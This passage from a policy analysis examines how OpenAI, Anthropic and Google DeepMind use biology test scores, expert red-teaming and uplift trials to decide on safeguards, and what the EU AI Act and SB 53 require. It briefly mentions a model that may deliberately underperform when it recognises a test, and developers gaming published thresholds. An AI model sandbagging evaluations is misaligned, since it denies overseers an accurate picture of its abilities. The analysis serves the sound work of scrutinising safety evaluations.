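Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and contrast it with the work of Wallace and colleagues, who tried to make a model as dangerous as possible before testing it. An average can also hide large gains for a few users. Suppose that 5% of people succeed without a model, and that one person in ten is good enough at using AI to raise their own chance tenfold, from 5% to 50%, while everyone else gains nothing. Overall success would rise from 5% to 9.5%, a ratio of 1.9, which is well within the trial's interval.

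## How developers act on paper scores

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each tightened the biology safeguards on a model before they knew whether it gave dangerous uplift. They based those decisions on written tests, expert opinion and a preference for caution, without a calibrated probability of danger. Their rules differ mainly in what a developer must show before leaving a safeguard off.

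### OpenAI's first High rating

Before OpenAI had the scores, it expected to need the High rating. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT agent a month later.

The results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) show no clear jump in ability. The model did no better than its predecessors on SecureBio's virology questions, where even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average. It scored higher than any other model on ProtocolQA but below the median expert's 42%. On the Gryphon questions, every model tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none matched the score the experts' most common answers would get.

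SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on tasks that require searching many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard literature questions, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

OpenAI also gave seven biosafety and biosecurity experts three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They were more doubtful about beginners, who would still need laboratory skills and judgment, and they found wrong details that could delay even a semi-experienced person by months. They worried most about a resourceful novice who keeps trying. Since OpenAI defines High as meaningful help to novices, the experts' views were at best mixed evidence for the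 rating.

OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, the new one was slightly better, and a series of small improvements could bring a model to High even if none of them looked important.

This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before. Suppose the probability of danger starts at 2% and rises by a quarter with every release. It passes the narrow filter's illustrative trigger of 6.25% at the sixth release, although no single release adds more than about 1.5 percentage points. But the argument works only if there is a fixed threshold, and OpenAI did not specify how likely meaningful help to novices had to be to reach it.

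Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating in almost the same words, again without definitive evidence. The Active Site trial was still running, so results from a large laboratory trial could not have informed either decision.

OpenAI was right not to require definitive evidence for any safeguard with reasonably small downsides. If "definitive" means 95% certainty that the model is dangerous, a developer should wait for it only when the safeguard would do 95% as much harm as it would prevent. However, a lack of definitive evidence is compatible with a 5% or an 80% probability that the model is dangerous, and these can justify very different safeguards.

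### Which tests decide the High rating now

OpenAI has kept giving the rating since then. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied it to all three models in the family, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test, TroubleshootingBench and the Gryphon questions, alongside red-teaming, outside testing and earlier wet-lab studies.

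The model passed OpenAI's "indicative thresholds" on three of the four, and the company concluded that it should treat the model as High.

The count of three depends on choices that have little to do with the model's ability.

| Way of counting GPT-6 Astra's results | Virology test | ProtocolQA | Gryphon questions | TroubleshootingBench | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's count, with refusals as correct | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 |
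| Refusals not counted as correct | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| As above, but with the 80th-percentile expert as the bar on every test | Yes | No | Yes (just) | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| OpenAI's count, without the two tests it may retire | Yes | No | – | – | 1 of 2 |

The third row differs from the second because OpenAI's threshold for the Gryphon questions is 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. All the models in the July 2025 comparison would have passed a threshold of 63%, the score of the 80th-percentile expert.

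OpenAI does not specify how many thresholds a model has to pass. If it retired the two tests that may be saturated and changed nothing else, an identical model would pass one of the two remaining tests, and nobody outside the company could predict its rating from that result.

OpenAI treats these scores as correlated with danger. A model that outscores good scientists on written tests is more likely to help a novice, so OpenAI acts when enough scores are high. Counting refusals as correct makes each score an upper bound on the model's test performance, but not on how much the model would help a novice. None of the four thresholds is based on results from laboratory work.

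OpenAI's wording has become firmer. In 2025 it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach", and in September 2026 it still treated GPT-6 Astra as High only as a precaution. In the November passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI "determined" that both GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold, even though their scores on the High tests had fallen slightly. The firmer wording may only reflect the style of a summary, but a reader could easily take it as a sign of stronger evidence.

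Outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra had a more visible effect on its safeguards than on its rating. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. It found no distinct step change in biological ability, with higher scores on some tests and lower scores on others. But with the separate classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests on a hazardous computer-based task that earlier pre-release models had always refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. That kind of problem can be found and fixed in three weeks, but a bench trial takes longer.

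### The tests for Critical

OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that could help experts develop novel threats, or one that could complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. Troubleshooting questions would be a poor test of how much a model helps experts, because experts can already troubleshoot. OpenAI instead asks models to predict unpublished laboratory results, which it treats as a proxy for some of the skills involved in biological design.

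| Prediction task | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of virus shells used in gene therapy | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Function of altered versions of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of harmless test viruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

For the last three tasks, OpenAI set the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It admits setting them was difficult and expects to change them. The threshold for virus shells is also based on expert guidance. These thresholds are reasonable as provisional choices, but they are opinions about what score would be worrying. Nobody has checked them against what experts achieve with a model's help.

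GPT-6 Astra passed none of the four, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. This reasoning makes a high score necessary for Critical treatment, so a low score is enough to rule it out. The reasoning fails if a model could give dangerous help with another part of the work, such as finding ideas, which OpenAI also lists as a bottleneck.

OpenAI has been more cautious in cybersecurity, where it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, citing test results and expert assessments. For biology, it has not published an equivalent statement of how sure it must be that a model falls short of Critical. A score of 0.53 against a provisional line of 0.60 leaves some doubt, although the score had not risen since GPT-5.6 Sol.

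Mowshowitz thinks the GPT-6.2 models probably don't deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident. He is concerned that a model may deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, and would worry more if OpenAI didn't already treat both models as Critical in cybersecurity. That rating offers some protection because measures such as tighter security for the weights guard against theft for any purpose, but it doesn't improve the filtering of biology requests.

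### A laboratory simulation with no threshold

Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory test of GPT-6.2 Astra is closer to bench work than any of these tests, yet it has no threshold. In the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI calls the test exploratory but doesn't explain why it has no threshold.

A threshold would need a comparison, such as how far a novice or a trained technician gets in the same simulation. It would also need some evidence that success there carries over to a real laboratory, which is far from certain because AISLE's models did badly when they moved from simulated tasks to real ones. The simulated facility was also advanced and well equipped, so a high score would mean more for a user with access to a similar facility than for someone working alone.

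But OpenAI set provisional thresholds for Critical despite missing evidence, and it could have surveyed experts about the simulation too. The more likely reason it treated the simulation differently is that the test is new and covers so much that experts would struggle to agree on which result should cause concern. Success at operating instruments may imply a quite different risk from success at interpreting data.

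OpenAI separates the tests it uses to assess High and Critical from "additional informational assessments". Turner also describes Bio-Probe, another exploratory test, which asks the model to predict whether experiments will support given hypotheses, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Keeping a test like this out of the formal decision is sensible while nobody knows what its scores mean, but it means that a very high score on the most realistic test would not automatically trigger anything.

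### Anthropic and the failure to rule out danger

Anthropic made a similar decision two months before OpenAI, with somewhat different reasoning. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which included tighter security for the model's weights and classifiers for a narrow set of weapons-related requests. The relevant threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic acted because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, though it had not determined that it had.

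Some of Anthropic's evidence about the biological risk from Claude Opus 4 came from a trial in which people spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with no laboratory work. According to the Claude 4 system card, participants with only the internet averaged 25% and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Using simple quantitative models, Anthropic had estimated that the added risk would be acceptable if scores with the model were up to 2.8 times the internet-only scores, but unacceptable if they were five times as high.

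Opus 4 was therefore below the lower threshold, but Anthropic still applied the protections. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which produced a gain of 1.7 times, without those protections. Other tests also influenced both decisions, but the threshold Anthropic used in practice for this trial seems to have been between 1.7 and 2.5, lower than either published threshold. The upper threshold was impossible to reach, because five times 25% is 125%.

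Those two lines are still the closest any of these decisions come to a calibrated rule. Anthropic started with how much added risk it considered acceptable and worked back to a test result, but it lacked evidence that better plans on paper lead to more success in the lab.

If a developer must rule out danger before leaving a safeguard off, it needs a low score to do so. This rule suits safeguards that impose little burden, such as the ASL-3 classifiers, which affected few ordinary users. If "ruled out" means a probability of danger below 5%, the rule fits a safeguard whose burden is one twentieth of the harm it would prevent if the model were dangerous.

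In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic distinguishes two thresholds: CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 for help with novel ones. The same problem is more serious for CB-2, because guarding against novel weapons as well as known ones can require a safeguard as broad as the Fable 5 block. Failing to rule out danger justifies such a broad block only if the possible loss is very large, and a rule based only on whether danger can be ruled out doesn't take the size of that loss into account.

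### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", the levels that worry the company. The company's tests also have lower alert thresholds, meant to give warning that a model may be close to a critical level. Reaching an alert threshold leads to further assessment and does not by itself establish that the model is dangerous.

In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for the first level of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and applied extra mitigations as a precaution while it continued to assess the model.

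The company again uses the score as a necessary condition, this time with a safety margin. The margin protects against a test that slightly underestimates the model, and it gives the company time to build safeguards. But the margin can be too small. If a model typically gains ten points between assessments and the alert threshold is five points below the danger level, a model can pass both before the next assessment. Choosing the right margin would again require bench results.

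Since September 2025, the framework's definition of the level has referred to uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm combines the probability of an outcome with its size, as the trigger rule does, and in this respect the definition is better than most. It still omits the burden a safeguard places on the people it obstructs.

### What the law requires

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53, the main laws in force on frontier models in those places, sets a standard of proof for turning on biological safeguards. Both use a numerical threshold to determine which models they cover, but it measures the computing power used in training, which a developer can know without testing the model on biology.

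The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, describes one way to comply. It calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art and that elicit a model's capabilities well enough to match what a realistic misuser could achieve. Question sets, red-teaming, simulations and trials of human uplift all count as evaluations.

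The Code comes closer to the trigger rule than any developer's own policy does. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, define measurable risk tiers, and allow a safety margin for the limits of their evidence. But the estimate may be qualitative, and each developer chooses its own tiers. A company could comply by describing the risk as "moderate", without giving a probability that anyone could later check.

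SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law describes in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law doesn't specify a probability of such losses at which a developer must act. Because developers must follow what they publish, a precise promise is riskier for them than a vague one. It is far easier for a regulator to show that a company ignored a numerical threshold than that it misjudged "meaningful" help.

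| Rule | How it uses the score | What leads to action | Error costs stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Correlate | Enough written tests above expert-based thresholds, plus judgment | Size of severe harm, but not the cost of safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical | Necessary condition | A score above a provisional threshold, plus judgment | The same |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 in 2025 | Necessary condition | Danger not clearly ruled out | An acceptable level of added risk, but not the cost of safeguards |
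| Google DeepMind | Necessary condition with a margin | Alert threshold reached, then further assessment | Expected harm, but not the cost of safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer's choice | Risk tier reached, after a safety margin | Probability and severity, possibly only in words |
| SB 53 | Developer's choice | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Size of catastrophe only |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first two entries in the last column are based on this definition. None of the rules compares that harm with the burden on biologists, so a developer following them can't tell a safeguard worth applying at 2% from one worth applying only at 60%.

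### Judgment and the problem of checking it

Developers have good reason not to base the decision on one score. ChatGPT agent's written scores had barely moved, but the experts who used it noticed both useful new abilities and serious mistakes. A rule based only on ProtocolQA would have missed both, and it would still clear GPT-6 Astra today.

Several weak pieces of evidence can also add up to a strong case. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% probability of danger and has five test results, each twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. If the results are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 32 and the probability rises to about 63%, just enough to justify the illustrative broad block. But if all five tests measure the same general ability, the last four add nothing and the probability is only about 10%, which is still enough for the narrow filter. Four written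 tests of troubleshooting probably overlap a lot, so a trial, a hands-on expert assessment or a simulation would add more than a fifth written test.

A developer who weighs all the evidence together can reach almost any conclusion. It can emphasise the expert who found mistakes if it wants a release, or the virology score if it wants a High rating. Outsiders see only the conclusion and a list of considerations. OpenAI, for example, does not specify what wet-lab studies would have to find to overturn its High rating.

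A published threshold can be gamed. A company under pressure to release could train a model to score just below it, or choose a prompt that produces the right score. Thresholds also go out of date, as those based on expert scores have. These problems are mostly reasons to commit to a decision rule before testing and to let an outside evaluator run the test. A developer could give the evaluator a confidential threshold in advance and publish it after the decision. It could still depart from the rule, as Anthropic did with the 2.8-fold threshold for Opus 4, as long as it explained why.

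The Active Site trial shows what such a commitment would add. Its 95% interval excluded a gain of ten percentage points on the core tasks, and OpenAI continued to rate new models High. OpenAI may well have been right to do so, because the newer models are more capable and the trial covered only novices working for eight weeks. But OpenAI had not said beforehand what result would lead it to remove a safeguard, so nobody can tell whether the trial failed to meet OpenAI's standard or OpenAI had no standard.
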